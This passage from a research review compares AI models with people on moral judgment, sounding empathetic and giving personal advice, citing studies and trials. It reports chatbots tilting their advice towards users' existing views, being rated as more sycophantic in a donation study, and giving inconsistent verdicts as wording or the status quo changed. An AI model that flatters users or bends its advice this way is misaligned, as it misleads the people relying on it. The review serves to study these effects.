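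The high correlations on the original scenarios are also less impressive than they look, because all 30 acts were clearly good or clearly bad. Judging by the average ratings that Schröder and colleagues report, giving one score to every act people approved of and a lower score to every act they disapproved of would have produced a correlation of 0.99, as high as the best model's.

Current models read much more accurately than these four and would probably detect most of the changed words, but the human raters seem to have missed some. They gave an average of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, presumably because some of them read it as "across", so a model that matched this rating would be reproducing their mistake.

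### When people disagree

Language models match people's moral judgments less well when people disagree with each other. People are more likely to ask for advice about those cases than about clear ones, such as whether to copy a classmate's exam answers.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dilemmas had an average of 32 verdicts each from other users. Because models train on Reddit, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from that forum. They asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and compared each model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the share among people. If 55% of people called an act acceptable and a model did so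 every time, the gap would be 45 percentage points.

OpenAI's models had the smallest average gap from people's judgments of any single developer's, at about 25 points. When nearly everyone agreed, the models were close to people. When people split almost evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models grew to about 34 points, because they often repeated the same verdict, usually that the act was acceptable. Pooling the answers of all the models helped only a little.

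This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. If Ruth asked one friend the same question 32 times, she would also get much the same answer each time, and an adviser whose verdict kept changing would be worse. The gap is a problem mainly when a model doesn't mention that people disagree, or when many people consult the same model. If a thousand people with the same evenly balanced dilemma each asked a friend, about half would hear that the act was acceptable, but nearly all might hear that if they asked the same model.

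Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts, using a list of 60 values such as honesty and compassion. People and models mostly used the same values, but the models relied far more on the most common ones. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. When the researchers gave the models a varied sample of the values people tend to raise on each topic, the match with people improved by 64.3%, so the models could evidently use a wider range of values when prompted.

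A model can agree with people about which factors matter but weigh them differently. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared how groups of people and models from 2024 and 2025 chose between two patients who needed the same kidney. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Differences appeared when the choice involved a trade-off. In one experiment, 289 people generally put age ahead of drinking, but could still favour an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of health or drinking, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

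The researchers also used cases that had divided people in earlier research. In several of these, most models chose the patient most people had passed over. The models gave more weight to how many years a patient stood to gain, while people gave more weight to how long a patient had waited.

People were also much more willing than the models to leave the choice open. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly, but the models almost never did. Changing the option to "I need more information" or "both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. These models started to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

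A later experiment by three of the same researchers had nearly the opposite result. In Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce's *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people and 12 models decided which of two patients should get a kidney, when one of the patients used to drink heavily, smoke or use drugs. About 68% of people chose the patient without this history, 3% chose the patient with it, and the rest left it to chance. Most of the models left it to chance nearly every time. Models using extended reasoning chose the patient without the history 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for models not using extended reasoning.

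Models that avoided coin flips in the earlier study chose them in the new experiment, and Hosseini and colleagues point to the similarity of the patients as the reason. The patients differed only in the habit, and the scenario ruled out any difference in how well the transplant would work. The habit was therefore the only basis for choosing between them, and the models treated it as an unfair one. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the unfairness of choosing by past behaviour at 5.6 on average, while people rated it at 3.9. The wording of the option doesn't explain the change, because "flip a coin" gave the same result in the new experiment.

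In a related set of scenarios, the models held patients as responsible for their harmful habits as people did, at 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.42. Where the models' written reasoning was available, it usually included the patient's responsibility but gave priority to equal treatment. The models also blamed patients much less when the patients had no way to learn that the habit was dangerous, which hardly affected people's answers.

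Judged by their agreement with the crowd, the models did badly here. But philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a patient's past behaviour should count against them, and many would say that someone who couldn't have known about a risk deserves less blame. On that point, the models may have been more reasonable than the crowd. Whether a model agrees with the crowd therefore doesn't prove it right or wrong.

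### Whether the verdict survives rewording

Even if nobody knows whether the crowd is right, researchers can check whether a model's verdicts stay consistent when the question is reworded. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that the verdicts often changed with the wording. The study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and included further experiments with new wordings and everyday situations. The models also showed a stronger omission bias than people, which means they favoured doing nothing more strongly, even when acting would help more people.

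404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. In dilemmas between self-interest and helping others, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not it meant changing anything. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required leaving things as they were, such as staying in the job. A user who wanted to quit such a job could easily mistake a model's advice to stay for a considered judgment about their duty to others.

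The models were also biased towards answering "no". For example, a model might say "no" when asked whether you should leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and "no" again when asked whether you should stay on the call. In everyday dilemmas like this one, reversing the question changed people's verdicts by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

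To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), the version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, while the version trained only to predict text did not. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such problems. That makes sense, because a rater who sees one answer to one version of a question cannot tell that the model would contradict itself on another version. Blind ratings of advice have the same weakness.

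Some of this inconsistency may come from the answer format. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), an older model, Llama 2, chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of its apparent preferences.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested newer models for the bias that Cheung and colleagues found. A model that answers "no" may be rejecting the proposal, but it may also favour the word "no" or whichever answer comes last. Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in many equivalent forms, more than 1.35 million times in all. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, others asked whether it opposed the action, and the order of "yes" and "no" varied. The resulting score is −1 for a model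 that always answers "no", 1 for one that always answers "yes", and 0 for one whose answers to the opposite questions are consistent.

Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a score of −0.91 when "yes" came first and about −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of these scores measures the pull of the word, and half their difference measures the pull of the position:

word: (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70
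position: (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

Most of the bias was therefore towards the word "no", and a smaller part was towards the answer printed last. With extended reasoning, the score of −0.91 moved 0.70 closer to zero.

A different bias appeared in some newer models. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off had a score of −0.08, so a test that only reversed the question would have found almost no bias. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. It would be more likely to tell users to approve of a plan if they asked whether to approve of it, and to oppose the plan if they asked whether to oppose it.

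The models did much better when Huang described both courses of action and let them answer in their own words. They made a clear choice 97.5% of the time, and those choices agreed well with the same models' numerical ratings of each course, with a typical correlation of 0.87. This is reassuring for personal advice, since few people demand a one-word answer. However, real users often name only one option, such as quitting, while Huang's free-text test always named both.

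Free text also can't remove a bias that comes from the situation the user describes. In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo published a study of whether chatbots favour the status quo in advice that affects the climate. In one of their examples, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to stop while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the rule already exists and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

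The researchers put 24 policy dilemmas like this to six chatbots, varying the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan was already in place, but only about 34% of the time when it was new. Two newer models showed the same pattern. Some caution about change is reasonable, because people may have planned around an existing rule and replacing it has drawbacks. A 36-point difference seems large for those reasons, but the study can't show how much caution is justified. The researchers found no clear sign of this bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

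Wynes suggests in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) that users ask a chatbot to argue for doing something new. If a model advises Ruth to stay in her job, she could also reverse the situation in a new conversation, saying that she already lives near her father and asking whether to leave him for a secure hospital job 400 miles away. If the choice is close, the effort of moving might justify staying put in both cases. But if the model recommends staying with equal confidence both times, its advice probably depends more on where she lives now than on what she or her father needs.

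## Ratings of empathy against doctors, therapists and crisis workers

People in distress may want understanding more than a recommendation, and language models are good at writing replies that seem understanding. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared how empathetic chatbots and healthcare professionals sounded. In 13 of the studies, at least one chatbot scored clearly higher than the professionals. The other two studies both involved dermatologists.

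Thirteen studies (not exactly the same 13) had data that Howcroft and colleagues could pool. The standardized effect size was 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT. If ratings follow a bell curve, this gives the chance that a random ChatGPT reply scores higher than a random professional's reply:

P = Φ(0.87 / √2) ≈ 0.73

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. So ChatGPT would sound more empathetic than the professional about 73 times in 100. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that the gap is roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

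Individual results ranged from 0.99 in favour of the professionals to 2.08 in favour of ChatGPT. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question about how empathetic a reply was. The other, which compared ChatGPT with neurologists, used an established questionnaire and found an effect of just 0.15, or about 54 wins in 100. Professionals answered their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two studies. ChatGPT was ahead by 0.48 in one and the professionals by 0.99 in the other.

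All the raters judged written text, and all the pooled results came from ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies and found a similar effect of 1.02, but it covers some of the same research, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Volunteer doctors on Reddit

The best-known study in both reviews is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly chose 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers for free after moderators check their credentials. They put the questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and showed both replies to each question, without names, to three health professionals, who preferred ChatGPT's reply 78.6% of the time. The raters judged 45.1%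 of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

The doctors could write as much as they liked, but they were volunteers who had never met the patient. Their replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. Quartz (2026) plausibly attributes the doctors' brevity to the other patients they had to see, but Ayers and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone spent on a reply.

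One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT expressed sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that needed urgent care and said blindness was unlikely. Raters gave the doctor 2.33 out of 5 for empathy and ChatGPT 4.67.

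Length explains part of ChatGPT's lead. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the doctors' replies, raters preferred ChatGPT's replies 62% of the time. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study of questions about breast reconstruction in which ChatGPT's full replies sounded more empathetic than the professionals', but its brief ones had no clear lead.

The raters didn't always prefer the reply whose information they rated higher. On a question about a head injury, the doctor's reply scored slightly higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's. The raters were among the study's authors and did not separately check the replies for accuracy.

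Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had students code 65 of the same pairs for 13 features, without knowing who had written each reply. The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed. On a scale from 1 to 3, the doctors' replies averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's 1.11. Ruben and colleagues warn that replies from anonymous volunteers probably don't represent how doctors write to their own patients.

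Raters may recognize a chatbot's replies even when the names are hidden. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines in which the doctors did better than ChatGPT, three evaluators correctly identified the chatbot's replies in 209 of 210 judgments.

Newer models still sound more empathetic than doctors on Reddit. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors rated the doctors clearly more negatively for empathy than they rated GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was rated worse than Gemini, so a recent model doesn't necessarily sound warm.

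### Trained crisis workers

Haste is a less likely explanation in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), because the human writers' only task was to respond with empathy. They and GPT-4 replied to the same ten short descriptions of good and bad experiences. For the first two experiments, the researchers chose the five most compassionate of ten online writers. For the other two, they recruited five trained volunteers from crisis lines in Toronto. They used all of GPT-4's answers.

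The 556 raters were all third parties. They preferred GPT-4's replies to the crisis workers' 74% of the time when they didn't know who had written them, and 62% of the time when the replies were correctly labelled. In the last experiment, where every reply had a correct label, GPT-4 averaged 3.91 out of 5 for compassion and the crisis workers averaged 3.41. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

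Only five crisis volunteers took part, and they normally comfort callers by telephone. The raters also found the untrained writers no less compassionate than the trained ones. Training may add little to the ability to write a kind paragraph, or its benefits may appear only in conversation.

### Patients as judges

People with an illness may react differently to a reply than healthy strangers do, so a few studies used patients as raters. Howcroft and colleagues found no study in which the person who had asked the question judged the answer. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* used 100 questions from a German website where specialists advise the public. Patients and specialists both rated GPT-4's replies as more empathetic than the website experts' replies, but the patients had not asked the questions themselves.

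Lupus patients who compared GPT-4 with rheumatologists rated GPT-4 1.32 points higher for empathy on a 0-to-10 scale in English, but gave it no clear lead in Chinese. In the cancer study that Howcroft and colleagues included, health professionals rated answers to questions from Reddit.

The best evidence about people's own situations comes from outside medicine. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak. Participants wrote about a complex situation they faced and randomly received a reply from either a person or an AI. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, and they rated those replies as more accurate. But participants felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the AI and the human writers did equally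 well when the replies were correctly labelled.

### The source label effect

Ruben and colleagues separated the effect of a reply's text from the effect of its author label. They asked 1,454 Americans to imagine being one of the patients on Reddit and to rate one reply. Some were told the truth about its author and others were not. The table shows the average empathy ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

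| Actual author | Readers believed a doctor wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the doctors', and labelling a reply as human raised its score by about 0.3. ChatGPT's replies therefore scored higher even when only the doctors' replies were labelled as human.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on how people's beliefs about who wrote a reply affect their ratings of its empathy. In nine studies, 6,282 people received replies about their own emotional situations, all written by AI. People who believed that a human had written the reply found it more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. This effect came mainly from replies that emphasised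 shared feelings and care. If people suspected that the supposed human had used AI, they found the reply less empathetic. ScienceBlog reports that some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when they could have had an AI's immediately.

### Why people choose a human

In four studies by Wenger and colleagues with 691 participants, people chose a human reply over an AI's between 57% and 62% of the time, knowing that the replies were truthfully labelled. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review of recent research, describes the same paradox.

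The first three studies used imagined situations, such as arriving to visit your father and learning that he has died. In the fourth, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each one. They chose a human 58% of the time. The researchers then got each reply from the chosen source, either ChatGPT or a stranger online. On a seven-point scale, participants rated ChatGPT's replies 0.26 points higher than the strangers' replies, both for empathy and for making them feel heard.

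This is less paradoxical than it seems, because participants in the fourth study rated only replies from the source they had chosen for that situation. If people choose AI for the problems it handles well, its replies will score highly even if a human would have handled the other problems better. The experiment by Yin and colleagues avoided this bias by assigning the source at random.

If people get better replies from AI but still want a human, one explanation is that hearing from a human is good for them in a way the ratings don't measure. Someone whose father has died may want another person to know about it and care, which is different from wanting a comforting paragraph. Robert Nozick's experience machine raises the same issue, since its users only feel as if they have what they wanted. Wenger and colleagues asked two related questions, about authenticity and connection to the writer,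 and found that AI replies did not reliably score higher than high-quality human replies on either.

The other explanation is prejudice, which people might lose with experience. Wenger and colleagues point to evidence that good experiences with AI make people less averse to it, and about a quarter of the participants in two of their studies already chose AI most of the time. Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, so they don't seem to have chosen humans because they expected more effort from them.

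Both explanations are probably partly right. In Ruben's study, the chatbot label also lowered ratings of trust and of the quality of medical information, which looks like general distrust of AI. But general distrust wouldn't explain why the effect in Rubin's studies came mainly from expressions of shared feeling and care. People may reasonably think those words mean less from a machine.

Researchers could let people get replies from both humans and AI for months and see whether their choices change. If people still choose humans once they know how good the AI's replies are, inexperience can't be the reason. If they switch to AI, they may have lost a prejudice, or they may have learned to expect less from other people. The second would be an adaptive preference, and an AI could be wrong to treat the switch as proof that it was better for them.

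### Whole therapy sessions

Therapy takes more than a single kind reply, so two research teams and a company have tested AI in full sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour.

In an early test described in Psychiatric News (2025), a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute typed session with the same role-played patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals rated the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists*, 29% rated the human as highly effective, while less than 10% rated ChatGPT that way. The two scored about the same for understanding the patient's inner experience. But 24% of the raters gave the human high marks for guided discovery (helping patients reach their own insights),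 compared with 12% for ChatGPT. This is weak evidence because the test used only one role-played patient, but a larger study found a similar pattern.

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (2026), Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues gave 65 university students with mild to moderate distress one 30-minute session each with a chatbot. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers also use to rate human therapists. The scale runs to 66 points, and 40 counts as competent. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1, and it reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions, according to Dolan's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (2026). Human therapists averaged 40.3 across 18 earlier studies, but in the six best of these studies, their scores did not clearly differ from the chatbot's.

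The chatbot scored higher than the human therapists on general skills such as expressing empathy and working collaboratively. It scored lower on identifying the beliefs behind a student's problem, guiding students to their own insights and adapting techniques to the individual. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and the human therapists had treated different people, some with more serious problems. But a general bias for or against AI would not easily explain why the chatbot scored higher on empathy and lower on technique.

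That weakness may be fixable. In Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, 227 people had live sessions with a licensed therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with an added system for clinical reasoning. Twenty-two clinicians scored the sessions without knowing whether the therapist was human. According to the company's press release, published by City AM as *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, the added system raised the models' average score by 43%, and 74.3% of the AI sessions scored above the top 10% of human sessions.

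Limbic was testing its own product, so other researchers should repeat the study. The clinicians saw a large difference between AI and human sessions, but the people in those sessions rated the two about equally. Either the participants couldn't recognise good technique, or the technique clinicians reward matters less to patients than clinicians think.

### Sounding kind, reading feelings and knowing what helps

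Sounding understanding, correctly inferring what someone feels and knowing what would help them are different skills. Suppose Ruth writes to a friend, "Dad fell again last night. I'm fine, just tired." The friend can sound understanding by replying that it must be exhausting, without realising that Ruth may feel guilty about living 400 miles away. A friend who recognises her guilt could still make it worse by urging her to move at once, when she might need reassurance, a night's sleep or a suggestion that her father get an alarm he can press when he falls.

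The research on empathy has mostly measured the ability to sound understanding.

| Research | Sounding understanding | Inferring feelings correctly | Knowing what would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Rated by professionals | Not measured | Partly, through ratings of the information |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Rated by third parties | Partly, through raters' impressions | Not measured |
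| Yin and colleagues | Rated by recipients | Recipients' ratings of accuracy | Not measured |
| Rubin and colleagues | Rated by recipients | Not measured | Only feelings straight after reading |
| Wenger and colleagues | Rated by recipients, mostly in imagined situations | Not measured | Only comfort straight after reading |
| Herbener and colleagues | Rated by trained students | Partly, as part of therapeutic skill | Whether the technique met professional standards |

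Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked raters whether each reply reflected the person's emotional state, but the raters could only guess at that state from the same description the writers had. The recipients in Yin's experiment knew how they felt, so their ratings are better evidence that a model can infer feelings from a written account. Emotional-intelligence tests measure a similar ability, but they use imaginary people.

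Inferring how someone feels is harder when they don't say it. Quartz describes a test in which Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford sent chatbots messages that hinted at suicide. The chatbots responded appropriately only about 80% of the time. When a user who had just lost a job asked a factual question, one chatbot answered it literally and missed the danger. Ovsyannikova's experiments didn't test whether crisis workers would have noticed such a hint, because the workers replied to finished descriptions and couldn't ask the person anything.

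## Trials that follow people after they talk to an AI

A kind reply from an AI may comfort someone for an evening without making their next month any better. To find out whether talking to an AI does people lasting good, researchers need randomized trials that follow up with all participants later. The results depend heavily on what the comparison group does in the meantime.

| Participants | AI group | Comparison group | Last measurement |
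|---|---|---|---|
| 2,302 UK adults | Discussed a personal problem once | Discussed a hobby with the same AI | 2 to 3 weeks later |
| About 420 people online | Discussed a donation with an AI | Discussed it with another participant, or with nobody | Straight afterwards |
| 296 first-year students | Chatted daily with a supportive chatbot | Texted another student, or kept a one-sentence journal | After 2 weeks |
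| 486 American students | Used a well-being app with an AI coach | Waited for the app | After 6 weeks |
| 1,964 Mexican women | Had a mental-health app with an AI agent | Waited for the app | After 6 months |
| 210 American adults | Used a therapy chatbot | Waited for the chatbot | After 8 weeks |

None of these trials compared talking to an AI with talking to a trained adviser, or following the AI's advice with following one's own plan.

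### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The trial closest to ordinary advice-seeking comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a broadly representative sample of UK adults in July 2025. Each person chatted with GPT-4o by text for 20 minutes, and about 95% came back two to three weeks later.

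The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. Eight groups talked to an AI model about a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for specific steps or general advice, and whether the model received personal information such as the participant's questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

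Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the AI's advice. Personal information raised this rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two features made no reliable difference. GPT-4o also gave the control group suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed its advice.

These figures are self-reported and don't show how often the AI changed what people did. Someone who already planned to see a doctor would count as having followed GPT-4o's advice if it recommended the visit and they went.

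The researchers also had GPT-4o grade each main piece of advice on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't rely less on AI when more is at stake, but their estimate also fits a modest decline in reliance. Most participants raised fairly minor matters, and very few received advice in the highest category, so the trial included hardly any decisions as large as Ruth's.

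The researchers measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into a single score, in which one point is roughly one standard deviation.

| When | Advice groups minus control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Right afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, because talking about hobbies briefly made people feel better. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and well-being was roughly back to where it had started.

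### What the null result can rule out

The intervals come from a Bayesian analysis, so given the data and the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true average difference lies inside them. A lasting average benefit of more than 0.04 standard deviations compared with a chat about hobbies is therefore unlikely. On a ten-point life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, 0.04 standard deviations would be 0.08 points.

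An average this close to zero is possible even if the advice had large effects on a few people. If it raised the well-being of one person in 20 by half a standard deviation and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, well inside the interval. Large gains for some could also cancel out losses for others. Luettgau and colleagues looked for such losses using short tests for depression and anxiety. About 6% to 8% of people in each group got clearly worse or crossed the threshold for likely illness, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby.

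The trial also had no group that didn't talk to an AI. If any friendly conversation with GPT-4o helped, both groups would have benefited, and comparing them would not have shown it. A large shared benefit seems unlikely, because well-being returned to about its starting level, but only a group that had no conversations could show whether it would have fallen without them. And two or three weeks is too short to judge career advice.

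People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. But among people given suggestions about their hobbies, the gap between those who followed them and those who didn't was at least as large, at 0.17. The 0.11 gap is poor evidence that the advice itself helped, because people who act on suggestions may be more ready to change their lives, or may give more positive answers.

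At the follow-up, participants whose AI had their personal information scored slightly higher (by 0.05) than those whose AI did not, but no higher than the control group. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how close they felt to the AI and how useful they thought it was. The paper also describes an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which access to past conversations did not affect people's social or emotional health but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend.

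Luettgau and colleagues did not record what participants would have done without advice, which is the biggest gap when comparing an AI's judgment with that of the person it advises. GPT-4o may often have recommended what participants already intended to do. If so, the two groups would have ended up equally well off even if the model's judgment was excellent.

### Better ratings, similar donations

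In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues asked participants to decide how much of a real £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Participants rated the AI, ChatGPT-5.5, as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, with effect sizes of 0.98 and 0.92, but also as more sycophantic (0.63).

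Donations averaged about £26 after AI advice, £28 after human advice and £30 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically reliable, but the experiment was too small to show that AI advice has no effect. The reported statistics imply that AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

The human advisers were also weak competition. They had no special training and wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. More than a third of the people they advised didn't believe they were talking to a human.

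When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly to make the donation decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation with users, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. The researchers think it adapted its advice to users' own views. A model that gives excellent answers on a fixed test may therefore give different advice to a user who has already said what they want to do.

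A donation is an awkward measure of what is good for a person, because someone who keeps the prize to pay a heating bill and someone who gives it all away may both have chosen well.

### A chatbot, a stranger and a journal

The University of British Columbia (UBC) trial measured loneliness. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with "Sam", an AI the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

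Only the students who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after writing. A researcher who measured only mood would have concluded that the chatbot worked.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the student partners did, as AI replies usually do in blind ratings. But students were more likely to express care in return when talking to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, though the trial didn't test it separately. The partners were also new students at the same university, so participants may have hoped to become friends with them.

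Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that an AI companion might do more for isolated groups such as elderly adults. Testing this would require a separate trial, preferably one that also gives some participants regular contact with a person instead.

### Apps compared with waiting

The most favourable results come from trials with a waiting list, in which the comparison group gets the treatment later, if at all. Such a result shows that people are better off with the treatment than without it, but some of the benefit may come from the attention or from expecting to improve.

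Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app in which an AI coach talks to users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. They asked students at three American institutions to use it at least twice a week. After six weeks, these students reported more positive feelings than a group waiting for access (effect size 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups but slightly faster in the app group, whose sense of belonging also grew. The app had no reliable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

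Most of these gains were only just statistically significant, and the researchers measured many outcomes, so one or two may be due to chance. More than a quarter of the students missed the final survey. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it.

Perhaps Flourish reduced loneliness and Sam did not because Flourish sends users back to other people. But Cachia and colleagues compared Flourish with a waiting list, and Sam might also have reduced loneliness compared with a waiting list.

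The Mexican trial is larger and more convincing. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports on women with mild to severe distress who were recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy, while the others waited for it. Over six months, access improved an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman with access would be doing better than one without it about 58% of the time. On average across the surveys, 50% of women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those waiting.

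Severe symptoms also became less common. Women with access slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed slightly less work. They were about a third more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, but this explains only a small part of the gain.

Use of the app fell quickly, from 82% of the women in the first week to about 10% after six months, yet most of the benefit lasted. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned useful habits early, such as sleep routines and breathing exercises, and kept them up without the app.

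Most of the outcomes are self-reports, so women could have exaggerated their progress to please the researchers. To check, Angelucci and colleagues told some of them the study's hypothesis, and this did not increase the effect. It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from the AI, since Mindsurf also has a mood diary and guided exercises.

The third trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises the study by Michael Heinz and colleagues. The participants had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and those who used Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list. Over the first four weeks, depression scores fell by about six points on a 27-point scale among users with depression, and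 by two to three points among those on the waiting list. Because the waiting group also improved, the whole six-point drop can't be attributed to Therabot.

These results are compatible with the null result from the UK. The Mexican women and Therabot's users had more room to improve than the British participants, who were a cross-section of the population. They also received weeks or months of structured help, compared with 20 minutes for the British participants. In addition, the British control group had a pleasant conversation rather than nothing.

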